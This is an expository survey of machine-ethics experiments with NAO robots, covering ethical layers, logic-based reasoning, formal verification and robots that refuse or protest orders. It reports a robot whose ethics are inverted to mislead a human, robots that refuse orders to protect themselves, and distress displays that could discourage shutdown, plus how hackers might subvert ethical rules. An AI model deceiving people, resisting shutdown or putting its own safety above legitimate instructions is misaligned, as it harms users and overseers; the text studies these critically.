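After making a robot that protects people, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) asked in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* how hard it would be to make it do the opposite. They imagine someone playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. The player's robot assistant, Walter, finds the ball with X-ray vision, points to the correct cup and stops the player from choosing the wrong one.

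The experimenters staged a version of this with two NAOs in a 3 by 2.5 m arena. Two marked spots on the floor served as response buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second, using reflective beads on clip-on helmets. Only the blue robot, the assistant, had information about which button was correct. The red robot was the proxy human, and the experimenters sent it towards the correct button in some trials and the wrong one in others.

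The assistant could take five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or stay where it was and point to the left or right button. About once a second, its ethical layer used the proxy human's direction of movement to work out which button the proxy was approaching, then predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the proxy human would always go to whichever button the assistant pointed to.

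The layer then calculated a score for each robot's predicted position:

q = 1/(1 + exp(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button in metres, β is 10 and t is 0.25. The score is 0.5 when the robot ends up 25 cm from the wrong button. It falls quickly if the robot ends up closer and rises quickly if it ends up further away, and β controls how sharply the score changes.

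Suppose the proxy human is walking to the wrong button. If the assistant does nothing, the proxy human will reach it, so d is 0 and q is 1/(1 + exp(2.5)), or about 0.08. If the assistant points to the correct button, the proxy human will go there instead. If the buttons are 1 m apart, d is 1 and q is 1/(1 + exp(−7.5)), which is above 0.99.

The layer intervened when the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2. The gap here is about 0.92, so the assistant points to the correct button. The threshold hardly restricts the robot in this game. Even when the proxy human is going the right way, the gap is just as large because one of the five options is to point it to the wrong button. But doing nothing then scores as well as pointing to the correct button, and the assistant did nothing.

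In the robot described so far, an action's score is the proxy human's score. Vanderelst and Winfield created two other robots by changing only the line of code that sets whose score counts and whether it is positive or negative. They ran each of the three versions three times with the proxy human starting towards the correct button and three times with it starting towards the wrong one, for a total of 18 runs.

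| Robot | Score for an action | Proxy human starts towards the correct button | Proxy human starts towards the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Proxy human's q | Assistant does nothing, and the proxy human reaches the correct button | Assistant points to the correct button, and the proxy human switches to it |
| Competitive | Assistant's own q | Assistant goes to the correct button and blocks the proxy human | Assistant goes to the correct button, and the proxy human reaches the wrong one |
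| Aggressive | Minus the proxy human's q | Assistant points to the wrong button, and the proxy human switches to it | Assistant does nothing, and the proxy human reaches the wrong button |

The competitive robot ignores what happens to the proxy human and takes the reward. For the aggressive robot, the minus sign turns 0.08 into −0.08 and 0.99 into −0.99, so the wrong button now has the higher value. The aggressive robot gains nothing from this and never goes to the correct button itself. Because it predicts as accurately as the ethical version, it misleads the proxy human only when necessary.

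### Who is responsible for the robot

Vanderelst and Winfield say the result is hardly surprising. A robot that helps people has to predict what they will do and know something about what they want, and those abilities are equally useful for cheating or hurting them. A dishonest manufacturer could use these abilities to exploit customers. Users or support engineers could choose bad settings, deliberately or by mistake. The researchers worry most about hackers, who might alter the ethical rules of an entire fleet of driverless cars.

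The researchers consider technical defences, such as encrypting the rules or having the robot check them with a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would carry on without its explicit ethics. They doubt that this would deter determined hackers, who might steal the keys. Even without the keys, an attacker might be able to switch the ethics off by blocking the connection. The researchers conclude that engineering alone cannot keep ethical robots secure, so regulation and legislation are needed too. They regard robots as tools and say people must always be responsible for making sure robots behave well.

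This is hard to dispute for the robots in the experiment. A person wrote the line that determined whose outcome counted, and the robot couldn't question the change. But the ease of the change doesn't by itself show that responsibility lies with people. A nurse who knows how to comfort a patient also knows how to torment him, and we still hold her responsible for what she does. Unlike the robot, she can decide how to use her knowledge. The conclusion therefore depends on the robot's inability to choose, which Vanderelst and Winfield assumed rather than tested. It would need a separate argument for a machine that could revise its own aims.

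The experiment also can't settle who is responsible or how to divide the blame. If a hacker reverses the sign, the hacker is plainly to blame, but a manufacturer that left the line unprotected may be too.

The 2018 paper goes further and expresses serious doubts about giving ethical decision-making to real robots on which people's safety depends. The first version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) still advocated ethical robots, provided that governance and legislation prevented misuse. In a blog post about that version, also titled *The dark side of ethical robots*, Winfield wrote that the benefits far outweighed the risks. Two years later, in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he wrote that he was no longer sure.

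The experiment gives these doubts only limited support. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicitly ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable because a few rules control their behaviour, and that turning an ordinary robot into a weapon is much harder. But they did not attack an ordinary robot for comparison, and they had full access to their own code. Leaving out the ethical rules would also not remove the danger, because a driverless car would still have to predict where pedestrians are going, and anyone who took control of it could misuse those predictions.

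However, the experiment shows that it is risky to put a robot's whole ethics in one line that can be changed. In the 2016 architecture paper, Vanderelst and Winfield listed adaptability among the advantages of a separate layer, since different users might prefer different ethical settings. By 2018 they thought it best that users could not change them.

### What the experiments left out

A robot played the person in all these experiments, and its behaviour was unusually easy for the assistant to predict. It was programmed to follow the assistant's pointing, walked in a straight line, and stopped if another robot came within half a metre. A real person might ignore the pointing, step around a 60 cm robot, or set off again after it had left. In the experiments on Asimov's laws, the experimenters also limited the proxy human to about 3 cm per second, while the robot protecting it could reach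 8. People usually walk at more than a metre per second, so a NAO would rarely reach them in time.

A desktop computer controlled the robots over a wireless link, and overhead cameras supplied the positions. The experiments therefore avoided one of NAO's main weaknesses, its limited ability to perceive its surroundings. Outside the laboratory, a robot would have to find people and hazards with its own sensors before it could predict harm.

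The experimenters also told the robot what counted as harm. They specified which table was dangerous or which button was wrong, and the robot measured harm by distance from that point. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that their layer could also run the Andersons' medicine robot, with a health worker or database supplying the expected harm and benefit. Combining the two approaches in this way would still require people to tell the robot which outcomes were bad.

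In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) at the University of Bergen built a version of the ethical layer and tested it where the danger was less certain. Their simulated world was made of square tiles, some of them covered in lava. The robot had no information about where the human was going, only which way the human was facing and how close the lava was. In one test, it tried to stop a human whose route passed near the lava but never crossed it.

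Making the robot less cautious would reduce false alarms like this, but it would also increase the chance of reacting too late. Asimov's laws don't help with this choice because they don't count interference as harm. As Alvarez and colleagues point out, a robot could obey the first law by never letting its owner leave the house. The owner could not order it to stop, since the first law overrides the second. This priority looked like a success when the fourth NAO experiment tested it.

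Winfield reports that in some of the Bristol group's later experiments, the robot called out "danger!" and waited for an answer. If the proxy human replied that it understood, the robot treated the proxy as responsible for itself and let it walk on. This is a simple form of respect for autonomy, although a confused person might give the same reply and the robot would accept it.

### How ethical Winfield thinks his robot is

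In his Robohub article *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answers the title's question with "not very". He had asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether his robot was ethical at all. She thought it was, in a limited sense, because it takes account of consequences, and any plausible moral theory has to give them some weight. The robot can therefore handle one kind of moral consideration, which isn't enough to show that it can choose the right action once everything relevant has been considered.

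Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie". He explains in the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016) that it behaves ethically because it is programmed to, not because it chooses to. He told the electronics magazine Elektor that something programmed to behave ethically can still be ethical, but that his robots, unlike adult humans, can't choose whether to behave well.

Winfield counts the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's classification because it models the consequences of its possible actions and uses rules to choose between them. He says it is far from a full ethical agent, partly because it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. The case for the "explicit" label is strongest for the NAO with Asimov's laws, which has to resolve conflicts between protecting a human, obeying an order and protecting itself. The case is weaker for the robot in the shell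 game, which considers only how far one robot will end up from a button.

Predicting consequences doesn't make a robot ethical either. Winfield's group also used a consequence engine to guide a robot along a corridor past five others without getting too close, purely for its own safety. The engine worked in much the same way in the hole experiment, where the ethical part was the short rule that put the human's outcome before the robot's.

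## Moral rules written in formal logic

In the Bristol robots, the moral rule was part of a formula that gave each action a score. Researchers have also written moral rules for NAO in formal logic, a notation exact enough for a program to work out what follows from a set of statements. Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State programs its robots to reason in logic and act on what they can prove. Winfield and three colleagues in Bristol and Liverpool used logic to examine the robot's program and proved which options it would choose.

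A robot that chooses its actions by logical proof can in principle give the reasoning behind each one, but its makers may not know in advance what it will conclude. If a robot has been formally verified, its makers know beforehand that its choices follow a stated order of priorities, and it can make those choices by simple comparisons.

### A language for beliefs and duties

Bringsjord (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. A deontic logic is a logic of duty and permission that can express an ethical code as formulas.

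His group's own language is the deontic cognitive event calculus. It builds on the event calculus, an established notation for stating which events happen, when they happen and what they change. It adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ is true. Since φ can contain operators too, the language can express that a nurse believes the robot knows a patient refused a pill. Saying that a robot "knows" something here means only that the formula for it is among those the robot stores or can derive.

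Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, write the duty not to do something like this:

O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

O stands for "ought", σ for the situation, ¬ for "not" and α for the action. The formula means that agent a, in situation σ, ought at time t not to do α. For example, if a is a NAO guarding a prisoner and α is hitting him, the NAO ought not to hit the prisoner while guarding him.

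The notation includes σ because simpler deontic logics, which attach no situation to a duty, lead to contradictions. These can arise, for example, from a duty that applies only when someone has broken another duty, such as the duty to apologise.

The ordinary "if" of logic is also too weak for moral reasoning, because it makes any conditional true when its first half is false. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* gives the example "If the robot had been more empathetic, Officer Smith would have thrived." The robot was not more empathetic, so this sentence is true in basic logic, but so is the same sentence with "suffered" in place of "thrived."

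A robot may know that the night nurse has the key without knowing that Anna has it, even if Anna is the night nurse. A theorem prover that treats knowledge like any other relation may substitute "Anna" for "the night nurse" and reach a contradiction. ShadowProver, the theorem prover that does the reasoning here, prevents this by temporarily replacing each statement about knowledge, belief or duty with a single symbol that nothing can be substituted into. It passes the result to a standard prover, then applies special rules for knowledge and duty, and alternates between the two steps.

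### Deriving whether an act is permissible

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used the language to formalise the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts that do both good and harm. Under their version, an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- it is not forbidden;
- its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set margin;
- the agent intends a good effect and no bad one;
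- the harm is not the means by which the good comes about.

They describe a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but leave it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about how things might have been.

To test whether a harm is a means, the prover deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the harm was a means. The researchers admit that this test is crude, but they used it to simulate dilemmas that psychologists had put to people. Someone still has to supply the numbers for good and bad effects, as the doctor did for the Andersons' robot.

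In his 2006 proposal, Bringsjord wanted the robot to prove that an act is permissible. In the 2017 version, an act counts as not forbidden if the prover finds no proof that it is prohibited. If nobody had written a rule about locking a resident in her room, the 2006 robot could not lock the door because it could not prove that this was permissible, whereas for the 2017 robot the act would meet the first condition by default. The 2006 policy is safer when rules are missing, but a robot that follows it might do nothing when someone needs help.

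Another weakness of the looser policy is that no program can determine in every case whether a statement follows from a set of axioms in a logic this rich. A prover with a time limit could therefore miss a prohibition that follows from the rules, and the robot would treat the forbidden action as permitted. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, accept that logics for ethics need new methods of automated proof, and sketch an algorithm that would help with part of the problem.

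### The robot that acts against its better judgement

Akrasia is the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgement. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) describes a man who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out and sincerely wants not to, but does so anyway among friends. The paper's military example is a robot that knows it ought not to harm prisoners for revenge and desires not to, but does it anyway.

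The group implemented a simple example on a NAO. The robot is guarding a prisoner of war and must choose whether to respond to an attack with violence, which would satisfy its goal of self-defence. Separate software modules handle self-defence and the treatment of detainees, and their requirements conflict.

According to Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab, the robot needs two abilities to conclude that it must not hurt the prisoner. It has to recognise akrasia, which the researchers defined formally. It also has to reason about acts it has not performed, as in "if I had hurt this prisoner, I would have been committing an akratic action". The ordinary "if" would have failed in this kind of reasoning.

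The demonstration shows that a prover can identify this kind of conflict when the language is rich enough to describe it. The NAO's conflict came from two modules that people had installed, which is closer to a software fault than to a weak will struggling with temptation. Bringsjord and his co-authors agree that only persons can be akratic in the full sense, because they think it requires consciousness.

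The problem can be treated as a software fault in which modules that might each work properly alone become dangerous only when they run together. Bringsjord's group therefore wants ethical reasoning built into the robot's basic software, where it could block a conflicting module from being installed or override a goal that breaks an obligation.

The lab also responded to Winfield's robot that dithered between two proxy humans. In a simulated world, a robot has a duty to give health packs to injured soldiers, but it has only one pack for two soldiers. The robot recognises the dilemma and looks for a way round it, such as dividing the pack in half. If it can't find one, it forces itself to choose. This deals with the indecision, but the simulated robot had its duties and the soldiers' condition in a form it could reason about, while Winfield's robot had to deal with moving machines.

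### The robot that heard its own voice

Bringsjord's group thinks moral competence requires some form of self-consciousness, since an agent must be able to work out things like "I am not to blame". The group had already simulated a robot called Cogito that wiped a red mark off its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. The programmers gave Cogito the rule that anyone who twice makes the same movements as it does, at the same time, is its reflection, but a skilled mimic would also meet that condition.

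Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues (2015), in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, then took on a harder puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each receive one of five pills, three of which are harmless and two of which make the robot unable to speak. Two robots get the silencing pills and one gets a harmless pill. A tester asks which pill they received, and an answer counts only if the robot can prove it.

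The experimenters staged this with three NAOs. They muted two of the robots, then tapped each of the three on the head in place of giving it a pill. When asked, "Which pill did you receive?", each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a silencing pill, failed, and attempted to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound. It heard itself, added this fact to its knowledge base, and tried the proof again, this time succeeding and saying, "Sorry, I know now!"

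The proof is short:

1. A robot that takes a silencing pill cannot speak afterwards.
2. I took either a silencing pill or a placebo.
3. I have just spoken, and that was after I took the pill.
4. Therefore I did not take a silencing pill.

The robots had the first two statements from the start, but the third became available only when one of them spoke. The third has to be in the first person, because a robot could know that "R3" had spoken without knowing that it was R3. The calculus has a special symbol to distinguish a robot's belief about itself from a belief about a robot with a certain name.

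An earlier simulation did not model hearing. When the simulated robot displayed "I don't know", the system gave it the formula stating that it had spoken, and a person had to ask the question again. In the physical demonstration, the robot detected its own speech, but the reasoning was the same.

Some news reports in July 2015 claimed that the NAOs had shown a degree of self-consciousness. The Responsible Intelligent Systems group in Utrecht called this a gross exaggeration in *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), noting that the robot needed only some familiar patterns of logic and a memory of what it had said. Observing oneself in this way is probably necessary for self-consciousness, but that doesn't make it sufficient.

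Bringsjord agrees. He doesn't believe that any of the robots are self-conscious, because he thinks a machine cannot have conscious experience, although he notes that some of his co-authors may disagree. He aims to build machines that pass well-defined tests, and he calls such machines "zombies". One can accept the Utrecht group's point without sharing his view of machines. All three NAOs attempted the same proof, and two failed because they had been muted. Muting a robot would not remove self-consciousness, so it is hard to see how the third robot's success could show that it has any.

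The puzzle does show that a NAO can use information about itself in a proof. A robot that has to explain its part in an accident would need to do this, whether or not it is conscious.

### A program that ranks its options

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, rebuilt the decision-making part of Winfield's ethical layer. The layer still simulates where each option would leave the robot and the proxy human, but it no longer merges the results into one score, which was hard to interpret and to check mathematically.

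The new decision-maker is a belief-desire-intention program. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Each rule has a condition that the program tests against its beliefs and goals, and an instruction to carry out if the condition holds. The NAO's program used beliefs and rules but no long-term goals. The researchers wrote it in Python, a language roboticists already use, so that it would fit in with the rest of the robot's software.

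Asimov's laws again supplied the priorities. The program compares two options in this order:

1. How far from danger does the human end up?
2. If the human has given an order, how close does the robot get to the place it was sent?
3. How far from danger does the robot end up?

The program moved to the next question only if the options were equally good on the one before. Options that both met a threshold counted as equally good. In most of the experiments, any position at least 1.5 m from the dangerous object was safe enough, so the program didn't prefer 3 m to 2 m. If both options fell short of the threshold, the program preferred the better one.

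This differs from adding up scores, because no amount of obedience can make up for putting the human in danger. It also differs from the Andersons' principle, in which a benefit can outweigh autonomy only if it is large.

When every option from the robot's ordinary controller would leave the human too close to danger, the program calls a planner. The planner proposes three points along the human's expected path where the robot could block the way. The robot can therefore start a rescue that was not among its tasks.

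### The experiments and the log

Bremner and colleagues tested the program with two NAOs in the four situations from the earlier work on Asimov's laws. The robot again behaved as the laws require.

The experiment on human safety shows how the ranking works. The proxy human was heading for the dangerous object A, and the robot could go to A, to the safe object B, or to one of three interception points. Going to A, B or the furthest interception point would have let the human get too close to A. There was no order to consider, so the program compared the remaining two points by the danger to the robot. Both were closer to A than the threshold allowed, and the program chose the one further from A. After blocking the proxy human, the robot carried on to B.

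A fifth experiment added two tie-breaking rules. If the human is far from danger, the robot prefers the point where it can arrive earliest relative to the human, which leaves room for errors in its predictions. If the human is close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, since a walking NAO may fall over. With these rules, the robot chose a later point and met the proxy human head-on instead of from the side. The interception was more reliable but happened much closer to the danger. The new rules were not the only cause, because the experimenters had also lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 m to 1 m so that the rules would work in a small arena.

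They describe one trial of each experiment and say it is representative of several. As before, the robots got their positions from overhead cameras and moved very slowly.

During each trial, the robot kept an "ethical black box", a log proposed by Winfield and Marina Jirotka and named after the flight recorders in aircraft. Its time-stamped entries recorded the robots' positions, the options considered, the simulated results for each, the program's beliefs, the rule it applied and the outcome of every comparison. The researchers used these logs to reconstruct the choices described above.

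After an accident, investigators could use such a log to see whether the robot had the wrong information or had the right information but ranked the options badly. They would still need other evidence of where people had been standing, because the log contains only what the robot detected. Bremner and colleagues note that some partly automated vehicles already have recorders, but that manufacturers have let only their own experts see the data. The researchers want the records open to outsiders, even if this exposes companies to liability.

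### What the researchers proved

Because an experiment tests only a few situations, Bremner and colleagues also used model checking to test whether the program would follow its priorities in every situation it could represent. In this form of formal verification, software converts the decision program into a model, runs it on every possible combination of inputs, and checks whether a stated property ever fails. The inputs here were whether danger was close and which option was better on each measure.

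The researchers wrote a property for each of Asimov's laws. In slightly simplified notation, the one for obedience is:

□((chosen(task 1) ∧ task 2 ≺ₒ task 1) → task 1 ≺ₕ task 2)

The symbol □ means "always", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The symbol ≺ₒ means "is better for carrying out the order than", and ≺ₕ means "is better for the human's safety than". So whenever the robot chooses a task that is worse for carrying out the order than another, the chosen task must be better for the human's safety. The property for the first law rules out choosing a task that puts the human in significant danger when the alternative is safer. The property for the third law allows the robot to accept more danger to itself only to protect the human or carry out an order.

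All three properties held, but the difficulty of checking them grew quickly.

| Tasks to choose from | Assumption about the inputs | Time for each property | States in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43 to 52 seconds | 1,192 |
| 3 | None | Abandoned after a week | Too many to finish |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 64 to 76 hours | 1,708,076 |

The assumption in the last row excludes circular rankings, in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. Such a ranking has no best task, so the program selects nothing. The model checker quickly found such a case when the researchers checked whether the robot would always choose something. They considered this a false alarm, since real distances don't produce circular rankings. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof that the rankings are consistent, provided that no two tasks have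 the same distance or time.

The model checker handled at most three options, while the robot in the experiments compared five during a rescue. The researchers argue that three is enough because the planner adds three tasks, but the program compares these with the two it already had. The properties concern pairs of tasks, so they probably hold for five as well, but the exhaustive check did not establish this.

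The check also covered a model of the program rather than the code running on the robot. This had caused trouble when Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified the earlier consequence engine. They had to rewrite it in special languages and place it on a grid of 25 squares, and the probabilities they calculated were very different from those in the experiments. For the 2019 robot, software extracted the model automatically from the Python code, which leaves less room for such differences. Bremner and colleagues believe it was the first formally verified ethical robot, but note that the laboratory scenario was simple.

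### What a proof leaves open

The proof guarantees that the program's choice follows the stated ranking of priorities, given the program's beliefs, but it cannot show that the ranking is right. In one experiment, the proxy human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object. The robot first rescued the proxy human and then walked into danger. This followed the verified rules, though a sensible assistant might have questioned the command.

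Louise Dennis, who worked on the verification, writes in her 2021 slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* that the people affected can, in principle, approve the rules or the numbers that represent their values. Verification then shows that the system picks the least bad option by those rules or numbers. But approving them can be difficult. Most people could say whether a robot should put safety before obedience, but few could choose between a danger threshold of 1 m and one of 1.5 m. In the fifth experiment, the threshold affected where the robot stepped in.

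Dennis also gives an example of reasonable-looking values that produce a terrible result. A smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect scores people's safety at +10 and their having to leave the house at −1, because leaving is a nuisance. When a fire breaks out, the home doesn't evacuate anyone. This is probably because people can become safe only by leaving, so the home would have to intend something scored as bad, which the doctrine forbids however great the benefit. The reasoning is valid, but the scoring wrongly treats leaving as a harm in all circumstances.

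She recommends checking particular cases as well as general properties, to see whether the system makes the choice that people consider correct. Checking a case like the fire would expose the smart home's problem. The same approach could have revealed that the earlier NAO would go to the proxy human furthest from danger. A model checker finds only violations of properties that someone has written down, and nobody had written one about which of two people to save.

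Verification would help catch the reversed sign in the shell game if the change came before the check, because a program that preferred the human to be harmed would violate the property for the first law. If a hacker altered the robot afterwards, the old proof would no longer apply.

Perception is the other open problem, and it affects robots that decide by proof just as much. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* describes a hypothetical robot with a perfect ethical reasoner. The robot would still have to work out the morally relevant facts from its sensor data, and a mistake at this stage could lead it to act wrongly. For Bremner's NAO, the relevant fact was that the human was walking towards danger, and a person about to turn round would have misled it.

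*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers an artificial agent that has to resolve an ethical problem using other agents' reports, some of which contradict each other. Logic is well suited to finding these contradictions and weighing the arguments on each side, but comparing the reports won't reveal a mistake that they all share.

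## Robots that refuse orders or step into human conversations

The verified NAO walked into danger because a proxy human ordered it to. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, programmed a NAO to refuse such an order and explain why. Other researchers have studied robots that protest at an order, ask about it, or interrupt two people who are talking. The moral part of these robots' behavior is mostly speech, an ability Malle calls moral communication. Their speech can also change what people consider acceptable, sometimes in ways the designers didn't intend.

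### Five checks before accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, separate understanding a request from agreeing to it. A robot may understand that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request, but it still has to settle whether to go. They list five things it should check first:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do this?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Priority and timing: can it do this right now?
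4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for the person asking?
5. Permissibility: would doing this violate a moral or social principle?

Earlier robots could do so little that they mostly needed only the first reasons on the list for refusing an order. A more capable robot will more often receive orders that it could carry out but shouldn't.

The last two checks come together in one rule:

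obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is what the speaker wants done. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to do φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone.

The robot's obligations depend on who is speaking. It is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except for things that only an administrator can order. In one demonstration, it refused an order because the speaker did not have the right relationship to the robot.

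The robot may leave something undone under a single principle, which is that any agent may decline an unsafe act. An act is unsafe if it might harm any agent, including the robot.

Under this rule, the robot declines whenever it is allowed to decline. A firefighter who is allowed to stay out of a burning building may still choose to go in, but this robot could not make that choice. The rule also doesn't rank harms, so a risk to the robot is as good a reason for refusing as a risk to a person.

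IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this swaps Asimov's second and third laws, since the robot puts its own safety before obedience. The Bristol robots kept Asimov's ranking. Anyone can wreck a robot that puts obedience first by ordering it down the stairs, while a robot that puts its own safety first might refuse to take a small risk for someone who badly needs help.

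### The NAO at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks with a NAO standing on a table. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. A person then told it to walk forward, and it replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeated the order, the robot said, "But, it is unsafe." The person said, "I will catch you," and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward.

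The two refusals sounded alike but came from different parts of the software. When given the first order, the robot had no information about any danger, so it adopted the goal. The walking script then switched on the sonar, which detected nothing to stand on, and stopped. The robot looked up the cause of the failure and reported it.

By the second order, the robot had stored the belief that the support was missing. From this it inferred that walking a metre might harm it, that the act was therefore unsafe, and that it was permitted to decline, and it never adopted the goal. In Moor's terms, the robot acted as an implicit ethical agent in the first refusal and arguably as an explicit one in the second.

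The rule about edges treats a step forward as dangerous unless the robot has information to the contrary, which the promise to catch it provided. The robot's explanations were less flexible, because the programmers had handwritten the procedure that matches each kind of failure to a reply.

The Tufts NAO's refusal follows from its rules, just as the Bristol robot's rescues followed from its scores, and neither robot could have done otherwise with the same information. Science News Explores is therefore too generous in contrasting the NAO with Winfield's "ethical zombie" on the grounds that the NAO can choose not to act. The Tufts robot differs in that a person can change its decision by giving it a relevant fact.

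### What happens if the promise is false

The rules that Briggs and Scheutz describe don't test whether the speaker can catch the robot or intends to. If he were lying or standing across the room, the robot would presumably still walk off the table.

A child on a wall who hears "jump, I'll catch you" looks at who is speaking, how close he is and whether his arms are out. Designers could give a robot rough versions of these checks. It could use its cameras to look for a person within reach, record assurances that turned out to be false, and accept exceptions only from people in certain roles. In the published rules, a person's role affects which orders the robot must obey, but no rule covers who may declare a danger harmless.

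In the demonstration, the worst outcome was a broken robot, and the person making the promise would probably have had to explain the damage. The problem is worse when someone else would get hurt. Suppose a supervisor tells a care robot to push a wheelchair down a ramp and adds that the patient has done it many times before. If she is wrong, the patient gets hurt. The robot should require better evidence for this assurance than for one that puts only itself at risk.

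Ignoring assurances altogether wouldn't solve the problem, because people often know things that a robot can't detect. Scheutz defends the ability to refuse with cases in which the robot is better informed, such as when someone tells it to wash the stove without realising that a pot of stew is simmering there. In the table example, the human was better informed. A robot that faces both kinds of case has to judge who knows more, and the five checks don't cover that.

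Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations a proof of concept. They planned to run the system through a range of simulated orders and situations, ask people online how appropriate the replies were, and then let volunteers command a NAO in person. Scheutz's laboratory also tried PR2, a robot that is better at grasping objects. When asked for something to cut with, PR2 identified the blade of a knife as dangerous and handed the knife over handle first. Many everyday orders call for this kind of considerate obedience more than for a refusal.

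### Protesting instead of refusing

A robot can also object to an order but leave the decision to the person. Briggs and Scheutz studied this in an experiment published in 2014, before the table demonstration. Each participant told a NAO, in ordinary language, to find and knock down coloured towers made of soda cans. When told to knock down its own tower, the robot protested and showed signs of distress.

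This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. It could therefore show how people respond to a robot's protest, but not whether a robot can work out when to protest. Jackson and Williams (2019) cite it in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* as evidence that robots can measurably persuade people.

Two later experiments examined what makes a robot's protests persuasive. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had people command either a small humanoid or a robot that did not look human, and both kinds protested aloud. In the initial results, the humanoid shape made no significant difference to what people did or to how much agency they attributed to the robot. This gives no support to the idea that NAO's childlike body makes its protests persuasive, though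 a null result doesn't prove that looks are irrelevant.

Speech was another possible explanation, since both robots had talked. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested whether people were responding to a voice or to the objection and its justification. They report evidence that a protest in words is useful even if the robot doesn't speak it aloud. If so, a cheap machine with a screen might object about as effectively as a humanoid.

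The NAO that protested over its tower had nothing to lose if the cans fell, and its distress was a performance. People who hold back because a robot seems upset may do so whether or not the order is wrong. A manufacturer could use the same display to stop customers from switching a robot off or cancelling a subscription. If a robot instead says how an order would harm a person, the listener can at least check that claim.

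Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that when to refuse and how to word the refusal are separate problems, and that robots need to solve both. The clearest example of why wording matters is a case where a robot doesn't object at all.

### When asking a question sounds like agreeing

Ryan Jackson and Tom Williams, computer scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, noticed a problem with robots that ask people to clarify ambiguous orders. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two, the robot asks which one. To save time, the software usually generates this question as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before checking whether the robot should carry out the order.

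This is harmless with cups. But suppose a person says, "I'd like you to punch Sean," and the robot asks whether he means Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. The question suggests that the robot is willing to punch one of them. Even if the robot refuses once the person answers "Sean Bailey," it has still suggested that punching is acceptable in principle.

Jackson and Williams give the Tufts group's software, DIARC, as an example. As far as they knew, it was the only robot architecture that could both reason morally and ask for clarification, but it asked its questions without first applying its moral reasoning. DIARC also ran the NAO that refused to walk off a table, yet by asking for clarification of a much worse order, it could seem willing to carry that order out.

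They tested the effect online with videos of Pepper, Aldebaran's larger robot. They recruited 60 people in the United States and dropped two who failed an attention check, which left 29 in each of two groups. All participants first watched a man ask Pepper whether an experiment was still running on a laboratory computer, which gave them reason to think the computers mattered. Participants then rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they believed the robot would consider it.

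In the next video, one group heard the man say, "Please inspect the computer." Pepper asked whether to inspect the one on the left or the right. The other group heard the same exchange with "knock over" in place of "inspect". Both groups then answered the two questions again.

Ratings rose more in the group that heard "knock over". The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied. The Bayes factor shows how many times more probable the data are if the groups really differ than if they don't. Statisticians commonly treat a factor above 100 as decisive.

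| Question | Likely range of the average first rating | Difference between groups (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the robot consider it permissible? | 2.4 to 3.4 | 1.04 (0.45 to 1.61) | 331 |
| Is it permissible? | 1.8 to 2.6 | 1.03 (0.49 to 1.60) | 310 |

These are large effects for ten seconds of video. Jackson and Williams had also found them in earlier experiments, where participants read dialogues and imagined the robot was asking them the question. Watching a robot question someone else seemed to affect people about as much.

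However, the design doesn't show that the robot's question was the cause. Only one group heard a human order the robot to knock over a computer, and the order alone may have made the act seem more acceptable. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and also that people may have become more accepting just because the idea had come up several times. A third group that heard the order and then saw the robot refuse, or stay silent, would have helped separate these explanations.

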